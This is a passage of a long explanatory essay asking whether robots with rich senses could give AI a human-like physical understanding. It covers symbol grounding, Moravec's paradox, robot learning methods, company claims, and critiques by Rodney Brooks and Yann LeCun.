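# Could robots with rich senses give AI a human-like grasp of the physical world within decades?

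## What the embodiment gap is and what would count as closing it

The embodiment gap is the difference between what people know through having bodies and what AI systems know without them. People learn what "heavy", "slippery" and "fragile" mean partly by lifting things, dropping them and breaking them. Most AI systems learn from text and images instead. Some roboticists expect machines to close the gap, perhaps soon, by seeing, touching, moving and learning from the results. Others think current robots are learning from the wrong kind of data, and some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that understanding needs a body. The dispute is partly about facts about robots, but much of it is about what "closing the gap" means.

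Picking a match out of a box and lighting it shows the difference on a small scale. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can explain how to slide out the tray, pinch a single stick and draw the head along the strip, as well as the chemistry involved. A person who lights a match uses very little of this knowledge. Her fingertips sense the edges of the stick, whether it is starting to roll and whether she has picked up two, and she adjusts her grip before she has thought about it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2025) recounts in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that when a Swedish laboratory numbed one person's fingertips, the task took her four times as long, though presumably she could still have described a match perfectly well.

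Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* compares language models to people who have read every book on sailing but never left dry land. It also gives the example of finding one shirt in a crammed gym bag without looking. This relies on feeling textures and resistance with the hand, and on proprioception, the sense of where one's own joints are and how hard they are working.

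Embodiment here means having a body through which a system senses the physical world and acts on it. In a post for Communications of the ACM, Shaoshan Liu and Shuang Wu trace the idea that intelligence depends on such a body from a 1991 paper by Brooks to the psychologist Linda Smith's "embodiment hypothesis" of 2005. Brooks proposed that intelligent behavior could arise from a machine's simple physical interactions with its surroundings. Smith's hypothesis is that thinking itself takes shape through the body's interactions with the world.

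### Grounding and the dictionary

Grounding is the link between a word or an internal symbol and the thing in the world that it stands for. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish five notions of grounding that writers often confuse, and call this one "referential" grounding.

*The Symbol Grounding Problem*, by the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990), is the best-known statement of the difficulty. It describes someone trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains unknown characters with other unknown characters, so the learner never connects any of them to a thing in the world. This is very hard for someone learning a second language, though people who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar because they already have one language and a lifetime of experience to draw on. Harnad thinks it is impossible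 for someone learning a first language, and he adds in a footnote that access to all of Chinese literature would not help.

That footnote now looks like a fair description of how language models learn, but their fluency in Chinese complicates it. Brooks, who is no enthusiast, grants that they became fluent with none of the real-world grounding that everyone had expected them to need. Fluency therefore doesn't require grounding, but it also doesn't establish whether the words mean anything within the model, apart from what readers bring to them. Harnad's target was also narrower than today's systems. He was criticizing programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules based only on the symbols' shapes. Language models compute with vectors, long lists of numbers adjusted during training, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the same puzzle arises for vectors in a slightly different form.

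Harnad also sketched a possible solution, in which a system begins with copies of what its senses deliver, such as the many shapes a horse casts on the retina. It then learns to filter those copies down to the features that reliably separate horses from mules and donkeys, and attaches a name to whatever passes the filter. "Stripes" gets its meaning the same way. The description "horse with stripes" then lets someone who has never seen a zebra recognize one, because "zebra" inherits its grounding from the two simpler words. If this is right, a robot would need direct sensory experience only for a basic vocabulary. People still argue about how large that vocabulary is, and whether it includes "slippery" but not "mortgage". Harnad built the sketch around vision and set motor skills aside in a footnote, though he expected them to be just as important.

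### Moravec's paradox

Unlike Harnad's problem, which is about meaning, Moravec's paradox is about skill. The paradox is that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, yet could not see and move as well as a one-year-old. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but took until the 2010s to match people at outlining each cat in a photograph.

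Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has had about a billion years to refine perception and movement, and perhaps less than a hundred thousand to work on abstract thought. The older skills are therefore highly developed and mostly unconscious, so they feel effortless and give engineers little to copy.

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) objects that nobody has tested the claim. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, but researchers discuss only the interesting ones. They don't mention judging how bright an image is, which is easy for both people and machines, or predicting stock prices, which is too hard for both. Leaving out enough such cases guarantees a negative correlation between what is hard for people and what is hard for machines. He also points to computer vision, once a favorite example of the paradox, which improved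 abruptly around 2012 when deep learning took hold. These objections seem right. Robots' hands really have lagged far behind computers' chess, but this pattern loses most of its value as a forecast if a skill can stay hard for decades and then improve quickly.

Alan Turing saw both problems in 1948, before the field of AI had a name. In a paper that Brooks quotes, he wrote that the sure way to build an intelligent machine would be to replace every part of a man with machinery. He said the machine should be free to "roam the countryside" so that it could find things out for itself, though this would seriously endanger ordinary citizens. He concluded that the technology of the day was inadequate for the task.

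### Three things "closing the gap" could mean

On the most modest reading, closing the gap means practical competence, where a robot can do with its hands and body what an ordinary person can, in places new to it. Testers could put the robot in a home that neither it nor its makers have seen, give it chores in everyday language, and compare how many it finishes, how long it takes and what it breaks with the results of a person doing the same chores. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, has drawn up fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old could do, such as hanging up a dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out and fastening at least one button, or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. Developers could train specifically for the tasks on a published list, so a serious test would keep its tasks secret, and Brooks remarks that it is easy to think of another fifteen or thirty.

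Conceptual grounding requires more, namely that a system represent and use physical concepts much as people do. Harnad also supplied a usable test for this, which is whether the system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. For "slippery", that might mean handling twenty unfamiliar objects, ranking them, naming the slippery ones, and predicting what will happen if someone carries them with wet hands. Experimenters could then compare the rankings and mistakes with people's. In a more demanding, zebra-style trial, they would describe in words a kind of object the robot has never encountered, then check whether it recognizes one and handles it properly the first time. The fullest version is what Harnad calls the Total Turing Test, which adds everything people do with their senses and bodies to the conversation of the ordinary Turing Test. That version also requires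 practical competence, but researchers can run the smaller ones on a system with poor hands.

The remaining reading is bodily meaning, in which things matter to the system itself because it has a body to maintain. Water matters in this way to a thirsty animal but not to an encyclopedia. There is no agreed test for this. If a robot stops work and heads for the charger whenever its battery runs low, its behavior fits both hunger and a line of code. Harnad makes the general point with a thermostat, which anyone can interpret as following a rule that is written nowhere inside it. He concedes that even a system that passed his own tests would offer "no guarantee" of subjective meaning. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized in artificial agents*, a 2015 paper, takes grounding in this wider sense, as meaning within the agent that does not depend on human interpreters, and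 finds that none of the many proposed solutions really works.

Researchers also disagree about whether anything is left over to test. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026; Shrikanth Narayanan, not the critic of Moravec) treat survival as just a long, difficult goal in a changing environment, which a sufficiently hard digital goal could replace. Someone who thinks all meaning comes from having a stake in one's own survival would object that this leaves out the point at issue, and it is hard to see what experiment would change either side's mind.

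A machine could reach any one of these without the others. Warehouse robots are already a small example of competence without concepts. Their suction-cup grippers pick up soft parcels reliably, helped by packaging that has changed over the years to suit them, and they need no idea of "soft" to do it. A home robot might become much more capable in the same way. A system with good cameras but no usable hands might sort the fragile from the sturdy as people do and still be unable to carry an egg. A bacterium keeps itself alive, which on some theories is the root of meaning, without skilled hands or a concept of anything.

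Much of the disagreement comes from mixing these readings. Brooks writes that robots will not learn dexterity from video, while Ma and Narayanan write that intelligence does not need a body. Both claims could be true, because Ma and Narayanan allow that physical intuition may well require a body and say only that intelligence can do without physical intuition. Similarly, a company that promises a robot housekeeper has not claimed that the robot will know what "clean" means, and an argument that it never will is no reason to expect it to fail at washing dishes. Harnad said that grounding is strictly a problem for people who want to model minds, but he added that grounded systems might perform better, especially in robotics. If so, practical competence and conceptual grounding are likely to help each other.

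### How robots learn

In most current work, a robot learns a policy, which is a rule that turns its current sensor readings into its next action. There are two basic ways to get one.

In imitation learning, a robot learns by copying demonstrations. A person steers the robot by remote control (teleoperation), often by moving a matching robot whose movements it mirrors, and records a task of ten to thirty seconds hundreds of times. Training then adjusts a neural network until it produces nearly the same movements from the same camera images. This has worked for towels and T-shirts, where hand-written programs had failed because cloth can crumple in so many ways. According to Holson, the method is inherently limited because the robot can do no better than the person at the controls, who usually feels little of what the robot touches.

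In reinforcement learning, the robot learns from a score, called a reward, instead of from demonstrations. It tries something, and training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. For the match, the reward might be one point whenever exactly one stick leaves the box. An untrained robot moving at random would almost never earn that point, and real hardware is slow and breaks, so engineers do much of this practice in simulation, where a robot can repeat a task thousands of times faster.

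The two methods combine well. In *Morphometric Imitation*, Sadjadpour, He and colleagues (2026) fitted recorded motions of human hands moving objects to robot hands with three, four or five fingers. The fitted motions looked right but were not yet physically workable, so the team used reinforcement learning to correct them. They then used the corrected motions as demonstrations to train a policy that works from camera images. Without any real-world practice, the policy succeeded in 89.3% of 300 trials on a physical hand, with 30 objects from ten categories.

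Many of the best-known recent robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Developers usually take a model already trained on images and text and train it further on recordings of robots at work. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) cites RT-2 and OpenVLA as examples and describes the purpose of such models as connecting broad knowledge of objects and instructions to action.

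*When Does Language Matter?* (2026) defines the policy as a function aₜ = π(oₜ, l). Here oₜ is the observation at time t (images, and sometimes readings from the robot's joints), l is the instruction, and aₜ is a list of numbers such as joint velocities or a command to close the gripper. The network converts patches of image and pieces of text into tokens, the units it computes with, and relates them all to one another. Designers have found two ways to turn the result into a movement.

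Early models predicted movement the way language models predict words. They divided the range of each number describing a movement into bins and predicted the bins one after another. Models usually plan a short run of steps at once, and D numbers per step over H steps make D × H tokens, according to *TOAST* (2026). An arm with seven numbers per step, planning fifty steps ahead, would need 350 tokens for one short movement, which explains why researchers want to compress them. Newer models mostly skip the bins, according to *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026). They start from random numbers and refine them over several passes into a smooth trajectory, guided by the images and the instruction.

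*CogACT2* (2026) is a current example of this newer kind. By default it receives four pictures: one from the main camera, one from each wrist camera, and one from the main camera a second earlier. It also receives the instruction and a reading of the robot's own state. A match slipping between two fingers would appear in such a model's input mostly as a change in the pictures.

These systems look a little like what Harnad proposed, since a trained network ties words to sensory input, but they are built in the opposite order. Harnad wanted the senses to come first, with language built on top of them. A vision-language-action model is trained on other people's words and pictures before it is given a body.

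Robot engineers also use "embodiment gap" to mean the mismatch between a human body and a robot's, or between two robots, as in the title of *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026). According to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a human hand has about 27 independent ways to move, with soft skin and touch all over, while robot hands have between 6 and 24 and rigid links. Video of a person therefore contains no commands that a robot could execute directly. In *Dexterous Robot Manipulation from Human Demonstrations via Contact-Anchored Retargeting and Residual Policy Learning* (2026), replaying human motions on four robot hands worked 17.1% of the time on average, and 79.5% once a learned policy corrected them. "Body mismatch" is a clearer name for this problem. It limits robots' practical competence, but engineers could remove it entirely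 without answering what a robot understands.

### Where the positions part

Four positions run through the debate:

- Physical experience at scale will close the gap. Figure and Tesla, which build humanoid robots, are betting on large collections of video of people using their hands. Liu and Wu, in Communications of the ACM, say that robots lack an intuitive grasp of physics and that interaction data, generated in virtual environments, could supply it.
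- Today's robots are learning from the wrong data. Brooks holds that dexterity depends on touch and force, which the recordings leave out, so that collecting more of them will not help much.
- Understanding does not need a body. Ma and Narayanan argue this for intelligence in general, and Coelho Mollo and Millière for referential grounding, which they think some language models may already have.
- Understanding needs a living body, or something close to one. Antonio Damasio tied reason to the body's regulation of itself, and Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living as itself a process of cognition.

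The companies and Brooks disagree about how much data a robot needs, whether simulation can provide it, and whether cameras can replace a sense of touch, all of which can be measured. Trials in unfamiliar homes are the most direct test. Brooks's case weakens if robots without touch keep improving there, and strengthens if they stall on jobs that depend on force. Such trials would do little to settle whether understanding needs a body. More useful evidence on that question would come from testing whether models with richer senses represent "heavy" or "slippery" more as people do than models trained only on text.

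## The case that physical experience at scale will close the gap

The optimists' argument has four steps:

1. A system comes to understand the physical world by acting in it and observing what happens.
2. General learning methods have beaten hand-built knowledge wherever data and computing power were plentiful.
3. Companies can now gather physical experience in bulk.
4. So physical understanding should arrive as fluency in language did, through training on enough of the right material.

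Few people defend all four steps of the argument. Most academics who argue that intelligence needs a body make no prediction about robots. The researcher best known for the point about general methods disapproves of learning by imitation, which robot companies rely on heavily. Those companies come closest to accepting all four steps.

### Learning by acting

Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *A Call for Embodied AI*, argue that only agents that live in the world and learn by interacting with it can truly understand it. A language model learns from a fixed dataset that engineers assembled, so it cannot check anything against the world. An embodied agent chooses where to look, acts, and revises its beliefs when the result surprises it. It also learns affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an object allows a particular body to do. A chair, for example, affords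 sitting only to a creature of roughly the right build with some reason to sit.

People who make this case rely mainly on a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein. As one kitten walked, it turned a carousel that carried a second kitten, so both saw much the same things. Only the walking kitten developed normal vision. This is good evidence that seeing without acting is not enough for a kitten, but weak evidence about neural networks, which learn in other ways. The passenger also had a body, but it could not control what it saw. If the result carried over to machines, it would count against training robots mainly on video of people's hands.

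Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, go further and argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches people across a wide range of tasks, cannot emerge without embodiment. One of their arguments is close to a definition, since if "general" includes what people do around the house, a general system needs some way to do it. They call this the clearest but perhaps least interesting argument. Their better argument is that language is only a compressed interpretation of reality. Any explanation of how we know a banana is ripe enough to eat eventually relies on somebody having eaten bananas of that shade without coming to harm. That seems true, but it shows only that someone must have had the physical experience, not that everyone who uses the knowledge must have had it, just as most of what people know about poisonous mushrooms comes from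 others who ate them.

Embodiment does not require a robot in either paper. Tan and Jaiswal's definition allows a virtual environment, and Paolo and colleagues include an intelligent router, which senses network traffic and adapts to it. They also consider the recommendation systems behind social media closer to embodied than language models, because those systems pursue a goal and learn from how people react.

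### The bitter lesson, applied to robots

The claim about general methods comes from Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed seventy years of AI research and concluded that built-in human knowledge repeatedly helped at first and then held the field back, while breakthroughs came from scaling up search and learning. In chess, researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition contest, statistical methods that did far more computation beat entries with built-in knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. Computer vision also eventually abandoned its hand-designed features.

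The lesson for robots would be that engineers should not program them with rules for how friction works or what a sleeve is. Sutton lists space and objects among the things designers should leave a system to discover. The success of learned policies with towels gives this view some support.

In these precedents, however, training data was easier to collect than it is for robots. A Go program can play itself millions of times for the price of the electricity, and speech and photographs were easy to record and copy. Sutton attributes the pattern to the falling cost of computation, but cheaper computation does not make a mechanical arm move faster or wear out more slowly. The bitter lesson is a good reason to prefer learning over hand-coding once robots have the experience to learn from, but it gives no reason to expect that they will get it.

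Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argues in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* that people misread the lesson as a ban on all assumptions about structure. The networks that transformed computer vision were built on the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in the picture, and Spiegel credits that assumption with much of their success.

Sutton and his former student David Silver have since argued, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), that AI is running out of useful human data and should replace it with data that agents generate for themselves, which get better as the agents do. Their example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs and then produced a hundred million more by trial and error, using a proof checker to test its attempts. They want agents that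 learn over a lifetime instead of in short episodes, act on the world directly, and are rewarded for measured consequences instead of a person's opinion of the action. Such agents would also plan with a world model, a learned model that predicts the results of their actions.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience," a 2025 paper by David Silver and Richard Sutton, argues that an agent that only imitates people can't get past the limits of their understanding of the physical world. An agent that had learned to reason by copying people five thousand years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one that copied people three hundred years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by testing their ideas against the world, which an agent that only imitates has no way to do.

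Most of the agents they describe are software, though. A health assistant learns from its user's heart rate and sleep, a tutor learns from exam results, and a robotic arm appears only as one of several instruments a science agent might operate. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says a system that learns from experience could be a robot but could equally "live entirely on the internet". On this view, AI needs experience but doesn't need a body to get it.

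Sutton's views support the robot companies' case but also raise another problem for it, because he objects to learning by imitation. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview published by Patel, he says that language models learn what a person did in a given situation, when they should learn what happens as a result of acting. He denies that imitation is a basic process of animal learning. Infants, he argues, wave their hands and see what happens, and nobody shows them which muscles to use. A policy trained on teleoperated demonstrations is a fairly pure case of learning what a person did. Sutton accepts that researchers could in principle start from human knowledge and then move on to experience, but he thinks that in practice they get attached to the human knowledge and lose to those who don't.

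### What the companies say they are aiming at

Figure presents its humanoids as a route to human-level intelligence in the home. Its *Project Go-Big* credits the biggest advances in machine learning to huge datasets, such as Wikipedia for language and YouTube for video, and concedes that there is no "YouTube for robot behaviors". To fill this gap, Figure films people from their own point of view as they do chores, in places provided by Brookfield, a property company with more than 100,000 homes. Figure argues that what people do should transfer to a humanoid because it sees from about the same height as a person and moves in a similar way. The first reported result was in walking to named places around cluttered rooms, a task that involves no handling of objects.

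Generalist AI states its mission as "general intelligence for the physical world". It records people at work in homes, warehouses and factories. Some of them use a pair of handheld grippers, which reduce the mismatch between a human hand and a robot's. The company's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* draws a comparison with GPT-3, a 2020 language model that could pick up a new task from one or a few examples in its input. The company reports the beginnings of the same ability in a robot.

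Physical Intelligence wants to build general-purpose models that could in principle control any robot to do any task. It also makes the most explicit claim about understanding. When it announced the public release of a model called π0, it wrote that future AI systems would grasp physical processes intuitively and reason about cause and effect, and that "embodiment is key to this". The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a more immediate business, in which customers upload data from their own robots and rent a model adapted to those robots.

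These are statements by companies that need investors. Physical Intelligence had no revenue when it was in talks at a $20bn valuation (Dina, 2026), and Generalist AI, a smaller rival, raised $400M at a $2B valuation (Dotson, 2026). Sutton also has a stake in his argument, because he co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning.

All three robot companies mainly promise practical competence, though Physical Intelligence's remarks about intuition and cause and effect reach toward conceptual grounding.

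### Needing a body is one claim, getting one soon is another

The claim that intelligence needs a body is independent of the claim that robots will soon supply what it needs. Spiegel accepts a version of the first and rejects the second. He thinks AI research should treat interaction with the environment as primary, but also that scaling worked for text and images because large amounts of both already existed, whereas a similar effort for embodied AI would need data "we simply don't have". Paolo and colleagues are enthusiastic about embodied AI but say it still lacks, among other things, a new theory of learning and a way to make skills learned in simulation work reliably in the real world.

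People can also expect capable robots soon without thinking that intelligence requires them. An engineer might believe that models trained on the web already contain most of the important knowledge about kitchens, and that the remaining work is to connect it to a robot's motors. That engineer would credit language models for a robot butler in 2030.

So evidence for one claim often doesn't support the other. The kitten experiment, for example, isn't evidence of how quickly Figure can film people loading dishwashers.

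### Does the analogy with language hold?

The final step relies on physical data being like text in the ways that mattered. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, has given some of the best reasons to doubt this and some of the best replies.

In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Levine imagines pointing a camera out of the window and trying to predict everything it will record. A model could spend its whole capacity on how clouds form and have none left for the pedestrians. Text doesn't have this problem, because its writers had already picked out what they cared about. In *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, Levine (2025) worries that language models may have become capable by copying mental representations that people had already formed, without learning how people formed them. If so, their fluency is a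 poor precedent for learning about the physical world, because nobody has written down comparable representations of how a wet plate behaves.

He replies that a robot has a job to do and can use it to decide what to attend to. Someone who watches a year of sports and only then learns that she must play tennis has mostly wasted the year, because she would have watched the right things if she had known beforehand. This is plausible for a robot learning by reinforcement, where the reward indicates what matters. In imitation learning, the purpose was that of the person who made the recording. Some of that purpose survives in the data, because the operator reaches for the cup and ignores the wallpaper. Demonstrations may therefore be more like text than ordinary video is, but they would then share text's limitation of being a copy of human choices.

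Robots would also have to combine physical skills in new ways. Levine's example from language is a model writing a recipe in the phonetic alphabet. It has almost certainly never seen one, because dictionaries use that alphabet only for single words. He reports hints of the same ability in robots. One robot folding laundry accidentally picked up two T-shirts and threw the extra one back in the bin, which his team had not planned. Another stood a fallen shopping bag upright, though he allows that the training data may include someone doing this. Patel worries that companies gather robot data task by task, whereas the internet is full of things nobody collected on purpose. If robots are poor at combining skills, each new chore will need thousands of examples of its own.

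Generalist AI suggests a more technical condition, that physical experience share two statistical patterns with language. A few words are very common and most are rare (a Zipfian distribution), and a rare word that appears once is likely to appear again soon (burstiness). Researchers have linked both patterns to language models' ability to learn from examples in their input. Physical work may have a similar structure, since someone who opens one unusual jar in a canning kitchen will probably open twenty. The company offers this only as a hypothesis and says the cause is hard to identify.

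The recordings must also contain the information the skill depends on. Text contains more or less everything a model needs to continue a sentence. If Brooks is right about touch and force, current robot recordings lack some of the information that physical skills depend on.

Physical data may be better than text in that mistakes are easier to notice. A robot can see through its cameras that it has folded a shirt badly and try again, whereas a person who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out. Levine hopes for a flywheel, in which useful robots go out to work, learn from their mistakes, and become useful for more things. He would like much of this learning to be by reinforcement, which would partly answer Sutton's complaint. Patel objects that companies have deployed language models very widely without any obvious flywheel. Levine replies that one already exists, run by developers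 who study how their models behave and correct them, and that automating it is hard but not profoundly so.

The optimists' view makes a testable prediction that as training data grow, each new task should need less additional data. Generalist AI reports this trend and sees no sign yet of it leveling off, though the tasks were simple and short, and the success rate from a single demonstration was 59%. If the data needed per task stopped falling while the tasks were still simple, the analogy with language would be in doubt. It would also be in doubt if models kept getting better at predicting the next recorded movement but their robots got no better in unfamiliar kitchens, or if robots worked in people's homes for years without improving from it.

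Comparing models trained in different ways would also help test the argument. Physical Intelligence built π0 on a Google model already trained on text and images, and Levine credits such models with the common sense to guess what happens to someone who walks across a floor marked slippery. Generalist AI describes its models as trained from scratch on physical experience. If models like Generalist's turn out to need web data however much handling they have recorded, then acting in the world contributes less than the argument's first step assumes. That step would look wrong if a model trained only on text and pictures could judge slipperiness as well as a robot that had handled millions of objects.

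## The case that today's robots are learning from the wrong data

More recordings will help robots learn a skill only if the recordings contain what the skill requires, and Rodney Brooks thinks the recordings lack it. His laboratory at MIT began building humanoids in 1992, and a company he founded went on to sell thousands of upper-body humanoids to factories. He also has a commercial interest in the question because his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots. Investors who expect humanoids to take over most human jobs within two years have asked him why the company bothers.

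Brooks's September 2025 essay starts with examples that optimists cite. Speech recognition, image labeling and language models all improved enormously through end-to-end learning, in which one network learns to turn inputs into outputs with few hand-written rules. Brooks agrees, and says the results made his head spin. His objection concerns the work engineers had done before the learning began.

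### Front ends

Engineers usually process a microphone's output before a speech recognizer learns from it. They typically sample the sound about 16,000 times a second, boost the high frequencies that distinguish consonants, cut the result into overlapping slices 25 milliseconds long, and split each slice into frequency bands. Much of this processing comes from telephone companies, which wanted to fit more calls onto a wire and so had to find out which parts of a voice a listener needs.

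A camera delivers an image as one long stream of numbers, which engineers rearrange into a grid so that neighboring points stay next to each other. The networks that transformed computer vision were also designed to recognize a pattern wherever it appears in the image, a feature Spiegel credits with much of their success. Kunihiko Fukushima developed that design in the 1970s from studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. For language, the front end splits text into about 50,000 kinds of token and turns each one into a list of numbers (12,288 in GPT-3) that places it near tokens used in similar ways.

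Brooks argues that in all three cases people had already worked out how to capture the signal so that someone else could hear, see or read it at another time and place. But there is no established way to record what a hand feels, store it, send it and play it back to another hand. He concludes that trying to teach a machine dexterity without first solving this is "probably dumb" and an expensive mistake.

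The three front ends have less in common than Brooks suggests. He describes them as simulating parts of human physiology without learning, but by his own account a language model's tokens and their positions are mostly learned from text. Many newer vision networks have also dropped the design borrowed from the cortex and cut the picture into patches instead. In every case, though, the recording was good enough for a person. Brooks makes this point about speech when he argues that if a listener can understand a compressed phone call, the signal must still contain everything needed to understand speech.

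Applied to robots, the same criterion gives a more mixed answer than Brooks's essay does. Someone who steers a robot by remote control, watching through its cameras and feeling almost nothing, can fold a towel, so the pictures must contain enough information for that task. Benjie Holson, whose criticisms Brooks quotes at length, explains that folding needs little force at the wrist and only a simple pinch, that the operator can see whether the grip is good, and that an error of one to three centimeters doesn't matter. Nobody could use the same setup to reach into the inner pocket of a bag without looking, tell the objects apart and pull out the two or three they want, as Brooks does with his carry bag.

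Video of people's hands is a worse source of training data than remote control, because it doesn't even include the commands that moved a robot. According to a press report that Brooks quotes, Tesla has workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts and pick things up. A robotics professor said such a rig probably captures details like the location of joints and fingers. Brooks replies that these positions don't show how much force the hand is applying. A hand holding a steel mug looks much the same whether it is gripping lightly or hard.

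Brooks's example of better data is a glove from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT. It holds a robot hand parallel to the wearer's own, about ten centimeters away, so that the wearer's fingers drive the robot's. The robot hand has touch sensors, and the wearer feels some of the force through the joints. Brooks first wrote that the glove also stimulated the wearer's fingertips, but corrected this after checking with Agrawal. He calls the glove a step, but says it is still a long way from capturing everything a person feels.

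### Learning the wrong thing

He also objects to what robots learn from the data. A policy maps sensing directly to action, whereas he suggests that people often follow a plan and use what they feel to adjust how they carry it out. Someone lighting a match plans to pick it up, turn it and strike it. If the stick slips, they change their grip but keep the plan. A robot would therefore have to learn both how to plan over small subtasks and how touch should modify each one.

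Brooks makes this point tentatively, and his contrast is already less sharp for current models, many of which output a short sequence of movements at once instead of a single action. This only partly answers his objection, because a robot that carries out all fifty steps of a sequence before sensing again has a kind of plan but can't use what it feels along the way to adjust it.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), Brooks connects the two complaints. He distinguishes a situated machine, which responds to what is happening around it, from an embodied one, whose own movements change what it feels from moment to moment. A robot with an expressive face that holds a good conversation is situated but hardly embodied. He thinks current training ignores inertia and force or tries to cancel them out, which turns robots into "just apps with legs and arms", and he marks the sentence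 saying so as the most important in the post. He makes an exception for suction grippers, which work because the cup and the parcel both give way. Cameras alone might be enough to train those.

In the scorecard, he also grades his own arguments. He is confident that his claims that companies are collecting the wrong data and learning the wrong thing will hold for at least the next ten years. He says a further argument, that learning may be the wrong approach altogether, "may not hold up".

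### What Brooks concludes

He attacks the plan to build humanoids that are "plug compatible" with people, able to step into existing manual jobs and do them as well for less money. He writes that "believing that this will happen any time within decades is pure fantasy thinking".

In the same essay, he still expects many robots to be at work within fifteen years, in different forms for different jobs. He says people will go on calling them humanoids, although they will have wheels for feet, one to three arms, and often simple two-fingered grippers or suction cups. Some will have eyes in their hands. In the scorecard, he expects the dexterity of robots in actual use to stay "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, though he adds that it may improve markedly by then.

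Brooks's argument about data doesn't by itself support his estimate of "decades". It implies that camera-only training will fail, but a company that accepted the argument could start recording force immediately. One of his readers agreed entirely about touch but thought that once the sensors were built, the computation would follow quickly. Brooks's long horizon comes from a separate judgment that the research will take years, convincing laboratory demonstrations years more, and products years after that. His 2018 predictions were more optimistic. They have dexterous robot hands generally available by 2040, with the note "(I hope!)", though that is a lower bar than robots doing every manual job.

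### The precedent of language models

Another reader objected that language models became fluent without the grounding that skeptics had thought essential, so perhaps enough video will teach robots to use their hands.

This should lower anyone's confidence in claims that some kind of data is indispensable, including Brooks's. But language models were trained on words, and could produce more of them without access to the things words refer to. A robot hand has to produce forces, which video doesn't record. A model can still infer some forces from their visible effects, since a sponge dents and a heavy pan makes the wrist dip. A video-trained robot could also learn the rough movement from people and then find the right force by practice. The precedent therefore gives some reason to expect success at jobs where force leaves visible traces, and much less reason to expect it at jobs like the bag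 pocket.

A third reader, a manipulation researcher who signed as Oliver, questioned how much sensing a hand needs. His group's robot hands manipulate objects for long periods without any sensing, because their soft materials adapt to whatever they hold. He agreed with Brooks about humanoids and expected sensing to matter eventually. The robot hands suggest, though, that good mechanical design can replace some of the missing data.

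### Which robots the argument covers

When a reader suggested infrared, ultrasound and other sensors, Brooks replied that he wasn't arguing against any of them. His claim was that training with "conventional RGB cameras", meaning ordinary color cameras, would not be enough. That criticism is quite narrow, and he names Tesla's camera helmets and Figure's plan to learn from household video as examples. But Figure has also used other data. *Part IV*, an unsigned survey of humanoid companies, reports that Figure's Helix model learned from about 500 hours of remote control.

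Brooks's criticism doesn't exactly fit many 2026 systems. CogACT2 uses the robot's own state as well as camera images, but it has no sense of touch, so most of his reasoning still applies. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics learns from human demonstrations, and Brooks considers any touch data in them very crude.

The robot hands of Sadjadpour and colleagues are less clear evidence for or against Brooks's view. Their final policy usually succeeded using camera images, which looks like what Brooks says will fail. But it copied demonstrations that the team had already corrected by reinforcement learning, so the demonstrations reflected what contact requires. If this approach extends to harder tasks, a robot may need information about force during training more than it needs a sense of touch when performing them.

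The criticism that today's robots are learning from the wrong data clearly doesn't apply to Digit, the warehouse humanoid made by Agility Robotics. *Three Ways to Train Humanoids, and Why None Solve Execution Yet* (Sahota, 2026) reports that Agility feeds sensor readings, joint movements and task outcomes from working robots back into training.

### LeCun: the wrong kind of model

Yann LeCun, who helped develop the image networks that Brooks uses as an example, now chairs AMI Labs, a company building world models. He also thinks robot companies are on the wrong track, but not because they lack touch data. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he argued for systems that can predict how each possible action would change their surroundings, because they can then plan by comparing the predicted results. Such a model would learn from video, images, audio and other noisy data, so LeCun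 would use much of the material that Brooks considers inadequate. The two agree mainly that robots need to plan.

One reason language methods might not transfer is that a language model can give a probability to each of its 50,000 or so possible next tokens, but nobody can list the possible next frames of a video. LeCun goes further, saying that language models are "completely useless, essentially" for real signals, such as those from industrial sensors, and that this is why there are no domestic robots (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*, 2026). He extended the criticism to vision-language-action models in a January talk in Davos, according to a summary (Stellar Moments, *Yann LeCun*, 2026).

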